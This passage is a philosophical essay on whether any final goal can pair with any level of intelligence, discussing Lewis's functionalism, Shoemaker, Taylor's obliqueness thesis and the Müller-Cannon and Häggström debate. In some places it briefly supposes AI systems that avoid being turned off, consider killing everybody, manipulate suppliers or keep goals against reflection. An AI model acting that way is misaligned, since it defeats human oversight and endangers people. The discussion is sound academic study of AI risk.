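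However, decision theorists build this freedom into their model, and they would have to give it up if there turned out to be an ultimate good that every agent must value. The model also contains nothing that corresponds to a level of intelligence. Every agent in it is perfectly consistent and updates without error, so agents can differ in how much they know but not in how well they reason.

The other arguments leave a similar gap. Reasoning ability differs from a stock of beliefs, since someone can know a great deal and reason badly. Even if the Humeans are right that no belief brings a desire with it, the *power* to form good beliefs might. To become good at prediction, an agent may have to care about evidence enough to look for it, and an agent with no inclination to carry out its plans might not count as planning. Perhaps these desires would be only for means, and a paperclip maximiser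 would have them for the sake of paperclips. But the arguments about depression and about Meane and Neiss don't bear on this, because in all of them the agent's ability to reason is assumed.

Having a goal may also depend on being able to reason. Smith's depressed person keeps a belief and loses a desire. Free pairing also requires final goals to be available to agents at every level of ability, so we would need cases in which someone keeps a desire and loses the ability to reason. Some desires might survive that loss. Sinhababu leaves it open whether a desire as simple as the desire to move one's hand could cause the movement without any belief. But it is hard to say what it would be to want to count the grains of sand on Boracay with no idea of what counting is, or of what would help.

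Smith defines a desire as a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, and what the agent does to bring it about depends on her beliefs about how to do it. Lewis's theory of mind likewise identifies mental states by their typical causes and effects, including their effects on one another. Beliefs and desires may still be two states on such a view, but each counts as a belief or a desire because of how it relates to other states. It is therefore not obvious that a desire would remain the same desire if it were moved into a mind with a different capacity for reasoning.

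## The objection that the principle rearranges things, not the roles they play

Recombination applies to duplicates of things that exist in some possible world, and Lewis's own theory of mind makes it doubtful that a goal is such a thing. He held that a physical state is a desire because of its typical causes and effects. A duplicate matches its original only in intrinsic properties. So if we put a duplicate of one agent's desire into a different mind, we may copy the physical state without whatever made it a desire. Lewis never raised this as an objection to combining goals with intelligence, but his papers on the mind contain most of its premises.

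### Roles and realizers

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis starts from "folk psychology", his name for our shared understanding of how people work. We use it constantly to predict one another, although, as with grammar, few of us could state its rules. It links each mental state to the perceptions that tend to cause it, the behaviour it tends to cause, and other mental states. This pattern of causes and effects is the state's role, and the physical state that plays the role is its realizer (Lewis usually says "occupant"). On his analysis, "pain" means the state that typically plays the pain role, and science has to find out which state that is. In humans it is presumably some pattern of neural activity. In other systems, Lewis says, it might be electrical activity in a silicon chip, or even the clatter of a vast heap of beer cans.

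The role of one mental state involves others, so these definitions look circular. Thirst sends you to the kitchen only if you believe that the kitchen has a tap. Lewis's solution, which he set out in "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972) using a technique of Frank Ramsey's, is to define all the mental terms at once. Suppose that folk psychology consisted of a single sentence:

Thirst typically arises from going without water, and the belief that there is water on the left typically arises from seeing water there. Together, they typically cause going left.

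Replacing the two mental terms with variables leaves a sentence with no mental vocabulary: some *x* typically arises from going without water, some *y* typically arises from seeing water on the left, and *x* and *y* together typically cause going left. If exactly one pair of physical states fits this sentence, the first is thirst and the second is the belief. Lewis calls this kind of definition "a package deal". Nothing in a creature whose states never guided it anywhere would count as thirst on this little theory. Actual folk psychology is richer and less strict, since a state need only play its role typically, and one that plays it imperfectly may still deserve the name.

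Lewis ties desires to behaviour by definition, which may seem odd given his principle of recombination. He replies that "the necessity is verbal". The state could have existed without playing its role, but then it would not have been a desire. Similarly, the mayor of a town could have existed without the town, but would not then have been its mayor.

This reply leaves "final goal" with two possible meanings in step 2, the premise that goals and reasoning capacities are wholly distinct. It could mean the goal's realizer, such as a pattern of charges in a machine that makes paperclips. The pattern has a location and can have duplicates, so by recombination some world contains a duplicate of it inside a much more intelligent machine. But a pattern that makes one machine look for wire may make another print a receipt or do nothing.

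Alternatively, "final goal" could mean the property of being in some state that plays the role of wanting paperclips. Anything with this property wants paperclips, whatever it is made of. But the property is not a located part of any world, so Lewis's principle does not apply to it in any obvious way. Lewis thought that such a property could not cause anything, because it amounts to a long disjunction of miscellaneous states (this neural pattern, or that state of a chip, or an arrangement of beer cans). The principle therefore lets us recombine realizers, with no guarantee that they will still be goals, but does not cover the property that is always a goal.

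Lewis does appeal to recombination in *Reduction of Mind*. He argues that if different physical states play the pain role in different worlds, then different states could play it in a single world, because any possible kind of thing can coexist with any other. For example, there might be space aliens or artificial intelligences whose mental states have realizers very unlike ours. As with the dragon and the unicorn, this puts two complete creatures in one world. Lewis does not infer that a state taken out of one creature would keep its role in another.

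### Others of one's kind

Duplicating the whole agent avoids some but not all of these difficulties. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considers a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Hardware state S is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what S does in calculators of this model. One 58C has a manufacturing defect, and S does something different in it. Lewis holds that this calculator, too, has that number in register 17 whenever it is in S.

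He says the same about minds. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) he describes a madman whose pain turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and who doesn't want to be rid of it. He also describes a Martian who dislikes pain as much as we do but has none of our neural states. To count both as being in pain, Lewis defines pain relative to kinds of creature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains. The madman is in the state that typically plays the pain role in humans, and the Martian is in the state that typically plays it in Martians. Desires work in the same way. A man might want fame although nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that is the desire for fame in people generally. Lewis accepts that what makes your states the mental states they are "is not entirely intrinsic" and to a limited extent concerns other people.

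Suppose we duplicate the defective calculator atom for atom and put the duplicate in a world where every calculator in the production run works the way it does. In the duplicate, S is not the state of having 6099241494 in register 17, even though the two calculators are the same inside. Similarly, a duplicate of a madman could lack a desire that the madman has. Recombination can therefore reproduce everything intrinsic to an agent without reproducing its goals.

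How much this matters depends on how unusual the agent is, because Lewis insists that such failures must be exceptions and that most members of a kind have states that play the roles. His view even helps free pairing at the low end of intelligence, because it allows for creatures that want things but are hopeless at getting them. In *Reduction of Mind* he accepts that a total and incurable paralytic could have a rich mental life and no dispositions to behave in any way. Similarly, a machine that wanted paperclips and bungled everything could be a damaged member of a kind whose other members make paperclips competently, but a whole kind could not consist of such machines.

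### Assigning beliefs and desires together

A desire also has a content, which makes it a desire for water rather than wine. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about Karl, including his physical history and the causal dependences among those facts, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. The interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that would give Karl good reasons for what he does and would be reasonable for someone with his evidence.

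Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, warns against taking Lewis's story about the interpreter too literally. For Lewis, beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, and people don't acquire them by being interpreted. The interpreter's principles are a vivid way of expressing what folk psychology implies about the typical roles of these states.

The interpreter has to settle beliefs and desires together, because very different combinations of them can produce the same action. Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a path, where exactly one branch leads to water, and goes left. On one interpretation, the agent wants to reach water, is 90% sure that it is on the left, and values reaching it at +1. On another, the agent wants to avoid water, is 10% sure that it is on the left, and values reaching it at −1.

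| Interpretation | Credence that water is on the left | Value of reaching water | Expected value of going left | Expected value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-seeker | 0.9 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Water-avoider | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

Both would go left, and both would prefer left to right by the same margin of 0.8. The result does not depend on these figures. Let the seeker's credence be *p* and the value of water be *v*, so that going left is worth *pv* and going right is worth (1 − *p*)*v*. The avoider has credence 1 − *p* and value −*v*, so going left is worth −(1 − *p*)*v*, which equals *pv* − *v*, and going right is worth −*pv*, which equals (1 − *p*)*v* − *v*. Each option is worth *v* less to the avoider than to the seeker, so the choice and the strength of the preference are the same for both.

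A subtler ambiguity remains even if the interpreter knows all of the agent's preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that in Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent's preferences fix only the products of probabilities and utilities. A probability of 0.6 with a utility of 0.2 gives the same product as a probability of 0.4 with a utility of 0.3. In their example, Karla considers two pieces of good news. One is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and the other is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. She may well think the second more likely, but an interpreter who knew every choice she was disposed to make could not rule out that she thinks the first more likely. They conclude that existing decision theories cannot give Lewis's interpreter what he needs.

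Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to recover beliefs from preferences alone. An agent's attitudes also have to fit the way it responds to evidence, including evidence it never receives. Someone might be afraid of clowns because the sight of a red nose and silly shoes would make him run, even if he never sees a clown.

Suppose the agent sees something glinting on the left and becomes willing to climb a wall to get there. This makes sense if the agent wants water, because a glint suggests water. An interpreter who says the agent wants to avoid water has to add that it took the glint as a sign that the left was dry. When the agent arrives and drinks, the interpreter also has to say that it believes the stuff in its mouth is not water.

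This makes the water-avoider strange but not incoherent. We can give it starting assumptions on which glints indicate dry ground, and it can then update on its evidence without any mistake. Elliott stresses that Lewis expected this. Lewis thought that the fit between states, evidence and behaviour would leave the contents of attitudes badly underdetermined, so he added "principles of humanity", presumptions about the starting assumptions and basic desires a creature can have. They mainly serve to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. An interpretation on which our agent treats every sign of water as a sign of drought violates them, so we should say that the agent wants water.

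Elliott also quotes a remark of Lewis's that bears directly on step 2: "The contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires." Lewis leaves open whether the system divides into smaller states with contents of their own. In a letter he was sure that it must split somehow, but thought folk psychology gave no good guidance on how. He compared ascribing a content to a mental state with using a number to index a temperature, as when we call a room 20 degrees though the number is not one of the things in the room.

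If Lewis is right about this, the decision-theoretic model supports free pairing less than it seemed to. The model allows any credence function to go with any assignment of values to complete possibilities. But on his view the two functions are coordinates we use to describe one total state, not parts of it, much as latitude and longitude describe a town's position without being parts of the town. Every latitude can be paired with every longitude, but it does not follow that someone could build a town at every point on the globe. Similarly, the free combination of credences and values in the model does not show that every pair correctly describes some possible physical state.

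### Skilled at one thing or hopeless at its opposite

The water example extends from beliefs to reasoning capacities. Imagine a machine that reliably fills a warehouse with paperclips. We would naturally say that it wants a full warehouse and is good at planning, but we could say instead that it wants an empty one and is very bad at planning for it. On this second description, whenever a well-informed observer would give an act a 95% chance of filling the warehouse, the machine gives it a 5% chance. The machine always chooses the act it thinks least likely to fill the warehouse, which is in fact the act most likely to fill it. The arithmetic is the same as before, however many acts are available.

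The same machine, making the same movements, can be described as skilled at pursuing one goal or as hopeless at pursuing the opposite goal. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at prediction and planning, so the first description puts the machine near the top of his scale and the second puts it near the bottom. If neither description were better than the other, the machine's goal and its intelligence would not be two facts that could vary independently. Anyone who changed one part of a description would have to change the other to keep the description true.

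There are good reasons to prefer the first description. The machine's supposed beliefs would be bizarre in the way the water-avoider's were. Being wrong every time also takes ability. Someone who guesses on a hundred true-or-false questions will get about half right. If she gets them all wrong, we should conclude that she knows the answers, since the chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Likewise, a machine that always picks the worst act for its purposes must distinguish good acts from bad as accurately as one that always picks the best.

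However, the principles that exclude the hopeless description do so by connecting goals with capacities. On Lewis's account, folk psychology credits anyone who has beliefs and desires with "a modicum of rationality". Elliott distinguishes this near-enough rationality, which allows for plenty of error, from the ideal rationality of decision theory. Ordinary agents don't need ideal rationality, but an agent that wants something must be at least near-enough rational, unless it is a damaged member of its kind. Below a certain level of capacity, therefore, no goals are possible, so some goals cannot be combined with some levels of capacity. This does little harm to Bostrom's thesis, whose "more or less" already allows for weak constraints on very simple minds.

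Lewis's limits on basic desires might be a more serious problem, because they are not confined to simple minds. He thought a "bedrock craving for a saucer of mud" would be unintelligible, and a bedrock craving for paperclips is not obviously more intelligible. An interpreter who wanted to avoid ascribing that craving could suppose that the machine really wants people to be happy and believes that paperclips make them happy.

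If the machine is dim, the better interpretation may well be that it believes paperclips make people happy. That interpretation is harder to maintain for a cleverer machine. If the machine can predict people's moods accurately enough to manipulate its suppliers, this belief would be like that of the brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution, and we would have to ask how the machine still gets everything else right. High intelligence leaves less room for strange beliefs, so the strangeness has to be in the goal. Since Lewis's limits are only presumptions and mainly serve to break ties, his theory seems to permit a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. But it does so because of how these principles weigh against each other, not because of recombination.

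### Testing a machine on many goals

Perhaps it seemed possible to describe the machine as hopeless only because we had watched it pursue one thing. Intelligence is supposed to be general, and a good planner can plan for many ends. If the machine also does well at other tasks, it is skilled, and we can establish this before we decide what it ultimately wants.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a formal expression in "Universal Intelligence" (2007). They describe an agent, π, interacting with an environment, μ, in a series of steps. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that the agent can be expected to collect in the environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The agent's intelligence is

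Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum is over all computable environments in which the total reward stays within that maximum. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Different environments reward different things, and an agent scores well overall only if it can work out what an unfamiliar environment rewards and then do it. Nothing in the formula mentions the agent's own goal.

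But agents have to pursue reward to score well. Suppose an environment rewards stacking boxes, and we put two machines in it that are equally good at predicting and planning. One wants reward, so it stacks the boxes. The other wants only paperclips, so it ignores the boxes and searches for wire. It might stack boxes if this would bring it paperclips later, but in many of the environments the sum covers there will be no such connection. The paperclip machine gets a low score, however well it can plan. If this is what intelligence is, free pairing is false, since only agents that care about reward can reach the highest levels. But this shouldn't reassure anyone worried about a brilliant paperclip maximiser, because the paperclip machine predicts and plans as well as the other one.

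We could try to correct the measure by asking how the machine would have scored if reward had been its goal. This question has a clear answer for a conventional chess program, but only because its programmers built the goal, a function that evaluates positions, separately from the procedure that searches through possible moves. If we reverse the evaluation, the same search will look for the quickest way to lose. There may be many ways to alter a machine without this division so that it pursues reward, each leaving it with a different level of skill. If we assume that one of them changes the goal and leaves the capacity alone, we are assuming step 2, so we cannot use the corrected measure to support it.

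Another correction is to keep the machine's goal fixed and vary only the circumstances. We replace reward with the number of paperclips the machine makes across all the environments, which measures how good it is at making them. We could equally measure how good it is at preventing them, and a better score on one measure means a worse score on the other. To know which score measures its intelligence, we need to know what it wants, and a machine that prevents paperclips well could again be described as wanting to make them and being hopeless at it.

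Testing the machine's predictions by offering it bets does not help. If we pay it in paperclips and it wins every time, it may be an excellent predictor that wants the paperclips or a terrible one that is trying to lose.

Looking inside the machine helps more. If an internal state typically occurs when there is wire in the stockroom, and helps the machine find its way there, that state is a good candidate for a belief that there is wire in the stockroom. The hopeless description requires it to be a belief that there is no wire there. Lewis could welcome this evidence, because he took beliefs and desires to be inner causes of behaviour. But we would again be using a physical state's role to decide what to call it, and that role includes its connections with states that we are interpreting at the same time.

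### Every arrangement of matter

The best defence of the argument from recombination applies the principle to particles instead of moving goals and capacities from one mind to another. The principle allows any arrangement of particles that fits in a spacetime, so if one of these arrangements would be a clever agent with goal G, then some world contains such an agent.

This version avoids the difficulty about roles if the arrangement includes everything in a world. Whether a state plays a causal role depends partly on the laws of nature, but Lewis thought that the laws themselves depend on the pattern of particular matters of fact throughout the world. If the agent's goals depend on others of its kind, the arrangement includes them too. For Lewis, the distribution of fundamental properties and relations settles every truth, including those about minds, so specifying all of it also settles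 what the agent wants.

Recombination still cannot establish that any of the arrangements would be such an agent. An analogy Lewis uses for another purpose shows why. He imagines a picture formed by a grid of a million pixels, each light or dark. The picture has properties of its own, but they are nothing over and above the arrangement of the pixels.

Let the grid have a thousand rows and a thousand columns. Each pixel can be light or dark whatever the others are, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures. Some of them are mostly dark and have a left half that mirrors the right. But no picture with mirrored halves has an odd number of light pixels, because each light pixel on the left has a partner on the right. This is so even though the pixels can be rearranged freely, and it doesn't violate Hume's dictum, because no pixel is necessarily connected with any other. Having mirrored halves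 and having an odd number of light pixels both describe the whole arrangement, and no arrangement fits both descriptions.

Someone who denies that a great intelligence could care only about paperclips can therefore fully accept recombination, because she need not claim that a capacity to reason is necessarily connected with a separate thing, a decent goal. She can say that "reasons superbly" and "cares only about paperclips" are like "symmetrical" and "has an odd number of light pixels". To answer her, we need to work out what it takes for an arrangement of matter to satisfy each description, and then whether any arrangement could satisfy both. Philosophers call the first task analysis.

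Lewis's theory is a partial analysis that we can try using. Let P be sensible starting credences, and let U be values that depend only on the number of paperclips. In Elliott's statement of Lewis's simplified principle of fit, P and U suit an agent if, after any evidence, it would do whatever has the highest expected value according to U and to P updated on that evidence. In theory, we could list the best act for each possible course of evidence. If the list is finite and some possible spacetime could hold it, recombination guarantees a world with a device that contains the list and always does the act listed for its evidence.

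This device behaves exactly as a superb reasoner devoted to paperclips would, but it is less clear whether it is one. According to Elliott, Lewis rejected any analysis that replaced inner causes with mere patterns of dispositions, and this device only finds an entry and acts on it. Its states may be too unlike beliefs and desires to deserve the names, though the states of a device that worked out its plans afresh each time might deserve them. Recombination guarantees that each device is possible, but we need the analysis of belief and desire to decide which of them, if either, wants paperclips. If someone describes an arrangement and shows that it would be both highly intelligent and devoted to paperclips, recombination does assure us that the arrangement is possible. But someone who thinks that great intelligence excludes such goals need never have doubted that matter could be arranged in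 that way.

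## The objection that goals and reasoning abilities share parts

Lewis's principle does not imply that a whole could exist without its parts. If having a goal partly consists in having certain reasoning abilities, those abilities may be parts of the goal, as Kreuzberg is part of Berlin. Step 2 would then be false, and the principle would not settle which goals can be combined with which abilities.

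Shared parts alone would not show that some goal is incompatible with some level of ability. Two semi-detached houses share a wall, so neither could exist complete without a part of the other. Nobody can build two designs as a pair if one needs that wall to be brick and the other needs it to be timber, but designs that need the same wall can be paired. To rule out a brilliant paperclip maximiser, a critic therefore has to show that its goal needs a shared part to be one way and its intelligence needs that part to be another.

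### Wanting something requires representing it

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible must be able to represent paperclips, and representing things is a cognitive ability. The agent uses the same representation when it plans. Suppose a machine has a model of its factory with an entry for the number of paperclips in the warehouse. The machine predicts how ordering more wire would change that entry, and it ranks its plans by the number it expects there. The entry is part of the machine's ability to predict and part of what makes paperclips its goal. If the machine had two unconnected entries, one for predicting and one for ranking, its plans would not serve its goal.

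If goals and reasoning abilities share parts, each goal requires some minimum of ability. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, gives an example in the discussion below her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis*: animals that cannot do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. A reader objected, correctly, that people often have goals they cannot achieve, but then recognised that Taylor's example concerns the ability needed to understand a goal. A child can want her grandmother to get well without knowing how to treat the illness, provided she understands what being well is.

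The minimum intelligence needed to have a goal may be lower than it first appears, because an agent can pick out a goal by relying on someone else's understanding of it. A pupil who has never understood the Riemann hypothesis can still want her teacher to prove it, since she only needs the idea of whatever her teacher is trying to prove. A goal might also be too long to fit in a small memory, which is a separate limit. Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for goals that are too complicated for simple minds.

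The need to represent a goal doesn't obviously set a maximum level of intelligence for having it. A machine clever enough to corner the wire market must represent paperclips at least as well as a dim machine does, so its goal and its intelligence both need that representation. Taylor has an argument, however, that could supply a maximum. We express our goals in terms of some ontology, an inventory of the kinds of things there are. Evolution gave us desires long before anyone knew any physics, and a much more intelligent agent might sort the world into kinds we have never thought of. Taylor suggests that paperclips seem most relevant at around the human level of intelligence and become a less natural category above it. She finds researchers' attempts to translate goals from an old ontology into a new one unsatisfying. The translation usually involves some distortion, as when we try to express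 Newton's physics in terms of relativity.

Distortion leaves an agent with decisions to make, but the agent can still have a goal. The machine might have to decide whether a bent wire that has never held paper is a paperclip, or whether one too small to see counts. Two machines might decide differently, and both would still be filling the world with paperclips. A more intelligent machine would also keep the ordinary category, because it has to deal with suppliers who think in terms of paperclips. Similarly, a physicist who knows what tables are made of can still order one.

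Taylor's argument is stronger against goals that depend on a false belief. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. A machine built to collect phlogiston could keep trying indefinitely if it knew little chemistry, but one that knew chemistry well would know that phlogiston doesn't exist, and could at most wish that it did. So there may be goals that a very capable agent could not seriously pursue, but acquiring paperclips is not one of them, because paperclips exist.

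### Armstrong and Shoemaker on knowing one's own mind

Philosophers have discussed overlapping mental states in a debate about self-knowledge. If you believe that it is raining, you can usually tell that you believe it. David Armstrong, who, like Lewis, identified mental states with brain states, thought that we know this by a kind of self-scanning, in which one part of the mind monitors another. On his theory, the state you are aware of causes your awareness of it, so the two are distinct states (Cox 2020, *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*). Armstrong used this against the view that we cannot be wrong about our own minds, because if the two are distinct, one could occur without the other (Cox 2021, *Introspection and Distinctness*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* gives the example of Kate, whose therapist wrongly convinces her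 that she resents her mother, although Kate gets this false belief from her therapist and not by introspection.

Distinct states can still depend on each other in practice. According to *Armstrong's Just-so Story about Consciousness*, Armstrong thought that purposeful trains of mental activity would be impossible without awareness of the mind's current state. An agent that couldn't keep track of its own plans could hardly carry out long ones. This would be a causal requirement, like a car's need for fuel, so it would not imply that the awareness is part of the purpose.

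The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied that if Armstrong were right, someone could be "self-blind". Parrott (2017) sets out Shoemaker's argument in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*. It concerns an imagined man, George, who is as rational as anyone and understands what beliefs are, but can find out what he believes only as other people can, by watching what he does. George's evidence might show that it is raining while his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. It would then seem reasonable for him to say "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining." But any rational person can see that this is absurd to assert, so George won't say it.

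Shoemaker adds that George knows how to use the word "believe". If asked whether he believes it is raining, he will see that he ought to say yes exactly when he would say yes to "Is it raining?" If he has lost his keys and has only a hunch about where they are, he will say "I believe they are in my office", as the rest of us would. So nothing George says or does reveals his condition. Shoemaker concludes that the supposed condition is impossible, and that a belief and one's awareness of it are not wholly distinct.

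*Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) argues that the connection is contingent and that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge. If these are different, George might know plenty about his beliefs and still lack introspective awareness of them. Parrott argues that even if self-blindness is impossible, rationality explains this better than overlap does. A rational person who can ascribe attitudes to herself must ordinarily take those attitudes to depend on her own assessment of reasons, so she has a way of knowing them that nobody else has. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), Shoemaker himself limits his claim to beliefs that are "available", meaning that their owner is ready to assent to them, reason from them and act on them.

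### Core and total realizers

Shoemaker distinguished two kinds of realizer to explain how two mental states could overlap. A state's core realizer is the physical state that plays its role, such as a pattern of charges in a machine that makes paperclips. Its total realizer is the core plus everything else the core needs to play that role, including the circuits that read the pattern and act on it. According to Parrott, Shoemaker made two proposals about how the belief that it is raining relates to the belief that one believes this. The two beliefs might have different cores but overlapping total realizers. Alternatively, they might have the same core, with the total realizer of the first belief forming part of the total realizer of the second.

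This distinction helps show what goals and reasoning capacities might share. In a conventional chess program, we can treat the evaluation function as the core realizer of the goal and the search procedure as the core realizer of the skill. Their total realizers overlap, because the program has no goal unless a search uses the evaluation function, and it does not plan unless the search has some way to rank positions. If "goal" and "capacity" in step 2 refer to the core realizers, they may well be wholly distinct, but moving the goal's core realizer into another mind might not move the goal. If they refer to the total realizers, step 2 is about the goal and the capacity themselves, but these share parts, so the principle does not apply to them.

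We can still change the program's goal despite this overlap. If we reverse the evaluation, the search becomes part of the total realizer of the new goal, as it was of the old one. Sharing the search makes it easier to combine the same skill with different goals, because every goal uses the search and none requires it to be weak.

The case is different when a goal and a capacity share a central part. A tick waits on a twig and drops when it smells a substance that mammals give off. A single state seems both to register that a mammal is near and to trigger the drop. To make the tick pursue something else, we would have to change what it can detect. Many learning systems may be more like the tick than the chess program, because the same connections help both to predict what will happen and to select what to do. In such a system, we may be unable to change the goal without also changing the capacity.

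But free pairing requires only that for each goal and each level of capacity, some possible agent has both. Even if no one could change a particular agent's goal without changing its capacity, a different agent, built differently, could have the pair. Parrott makes a related observation about Shoemaker, who wanted the link between a belief and awareness of it to hold necessarily. An overlap between the realizers in creatures like us was therefore not enough for him, which is perhaps why he wrote about the essence of mental states. A critic of free pairing would similarly have to show that no possible agent could combine caring only about paperclips with excellent planning, whether the two shared a core or had separate ones. Neither side of the debate about self-knowledge gives us a reason to think that no such agent is possible.

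Another part of Shoemaker's view might help the critic more. He held that awareness of one's beliefs and desires is nothing more than having them together with, as Cox quotes him, "a certain degree of rationality, intelligence, and conceptual capacity". On this view, someone who has a belief, enough intelligence, and the concept of belief thereby has a second belief about the first, and their intelligence is part of what makes up that second belief. A critic of free pairing could similarly propose that anyone with true beliefs about what is worth pursuing and enough intelligence thereby wants to pursue it. Intelligence above a certain level would then exclude a life devoted to paperclips.

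Shoemaker's argument about George doesn't support this parallel. It relies on George's supposed defect never showing, which makes it tempting to deny that he has one. A paperclip maximiser that knew which ends were worthwhile but did not care would constantly show its indifference by making paperclips. We can tell it apart from an agent that does care, so we have no similar reason to deny that it is possible.

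Cox discusses a better parallel. Jane wants to exercise because she wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise is a means to that. Michael Smith insists that beliefs and desires are distinct, yet he holds that Jane's desire to exercise is just her desire for health and her belief about exercise, suitably related. Many philosophers agree. One popular argument for this view starts from the fact that a fully rational person with that desire and belief could not fail to want to exercise. Cox replies that this necessary connection does not show that the desire to exercise is made up of the other two states, and that philosophers have already learned this lesson in the case of self-knowledge.

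If Smith is right, a paperclip maximiser's desire for wire is partly made up of its belief that paperclips come from wire. Desires for means then overlap with beliefs, and we should expect them to change as an agent learns more. This doesn't threaten step 2, which concerns only final goals. Hume gave a similar example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but cannot say why he hates pain. Jane's beliefs explain her desire to exercise only because she already had a desire for health. In the critic's parallel, the agent starts with only beliefs, and Humeans and believers in besires have long disagreed about whether beliefs alone could produce a desire.

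### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

The overlap discussed so far is between a particular goal and the abilities it requires. Taylor's main claim is that agents in general tend not to have separate parts for beliefs and values. She rejects two opposing views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, holds a strong orthogonality thesis, on which there is no extra difficulty in an intelligent agent having a given goal, beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. The opposite extreme, "diagonality", is the view that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor's own "obliqueness thesis" is that values change as an agent becomes more intelligent, but different agents do not all end up with the same ones.

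One of her arguments is about coherence. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a little to swap one fruit for another it prefers. A trader can repeat the same three swaps over and over, taking its money each time. Intelligent agents will tend to get rid of preferences like these, so there is a limit to how intelligent a mind with badly incoherent values can be. But this limit applies to the structure of an agent's preferences, not to what they are about. An agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer is perfectly coherent, so a trader can't exploit it this way.

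Another argument starts from the fact that very different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices, as with the agent that went left at the fork. Taylor infers that if an agent's beliefs are not independent of its intelligence, its values probably are not either.

She rightly regards this argument as weaker than the one about coherence. The combinations are on a par only if we ignore the agent's evidence, and the better the agent learns from evidence, the fewer combinations fit.

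Taylor's most unusual argument concerns questions that evidence does not settle. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted, by running a market in which computer programs bet on them. As it runs, its probabilities become more consistent with one another, but for undecidable statements, which no proof could settle either way, they need not approach any particular answer. Taylor imagines an agent that estimates the worth of outcomes in the same way. The longer it thought, the more its estimates would change, but no facts would force every such agent to agree.

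Taylor thinks people are somewhat like this. They revise their values by talking and reflecting, and no one has found a part of the brain that holds values unaffected by reflection. That may well be right about people, and it would make it harder to say what anyone's final goals are. But it does not follow that every possible agent is like this, and she does not claim that it does. In the same discussion, she argues against diagonality on the ground that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. Her thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and values are natural or likely, while free pairing concerns only which are possible.

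### Intelligence that judges ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue for a closer connection between intelligence and goals. They examine a familiar argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence". The first is about *general* intelligence, which is what people have, only more of it. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, they say, the argument is invalid.

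Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could question that goal and stop. Müller and Cannon expect an agent that greatly surpasses us in virtually every domain to have this ability too. If they are right, intelligence and whatever fixes an agent's goals share this ability, which might not combine with every goal.

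Müller and Cannon also argue that a defender of orthogonality cannot exclude this kind of reflection. A program that is good only at choosing moves in Go is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it has to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win more often if it killed everybody. They ask why an agent that can have these thoughts should be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. The line between the permitted and excluded thoughts seems arbitrary to them. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

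The general is an awkward example for them, because she gives up the battle for an instrumental reason, to win the war. She would be reflecting on her final goal if she asked whether the war was worth winning, but a general could be extremely good at her job without ever asking that.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by distinguishing two senses in which an agent can have access to a thought. In the weak sense, an agent has access to a thought if it can consider whether the thought is true. A superintelligent Go player has weak access to every thought that we can have, including the thought that killing all humans would be bad. In the strong sense, an agent has access to a thought only if it can also come to believe it. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese,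 because that is false. So if the Go player never concludes that killing everybody would have negative utility, this may be because it uses "negative utility" to mean winning fewer games, and in that sense the claim is false.

Häggström uses this to explain why an agent might reflect on its goal and keep it. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Since it has not yet changed its mind, it judges both by how many paperclips would result, and it will usually make more if it keeps its current goal. He allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might offer to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would agree because that would lead to more paperclips.

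The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that some other goal was better by a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that if the machine switched for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which his opponents doubt.

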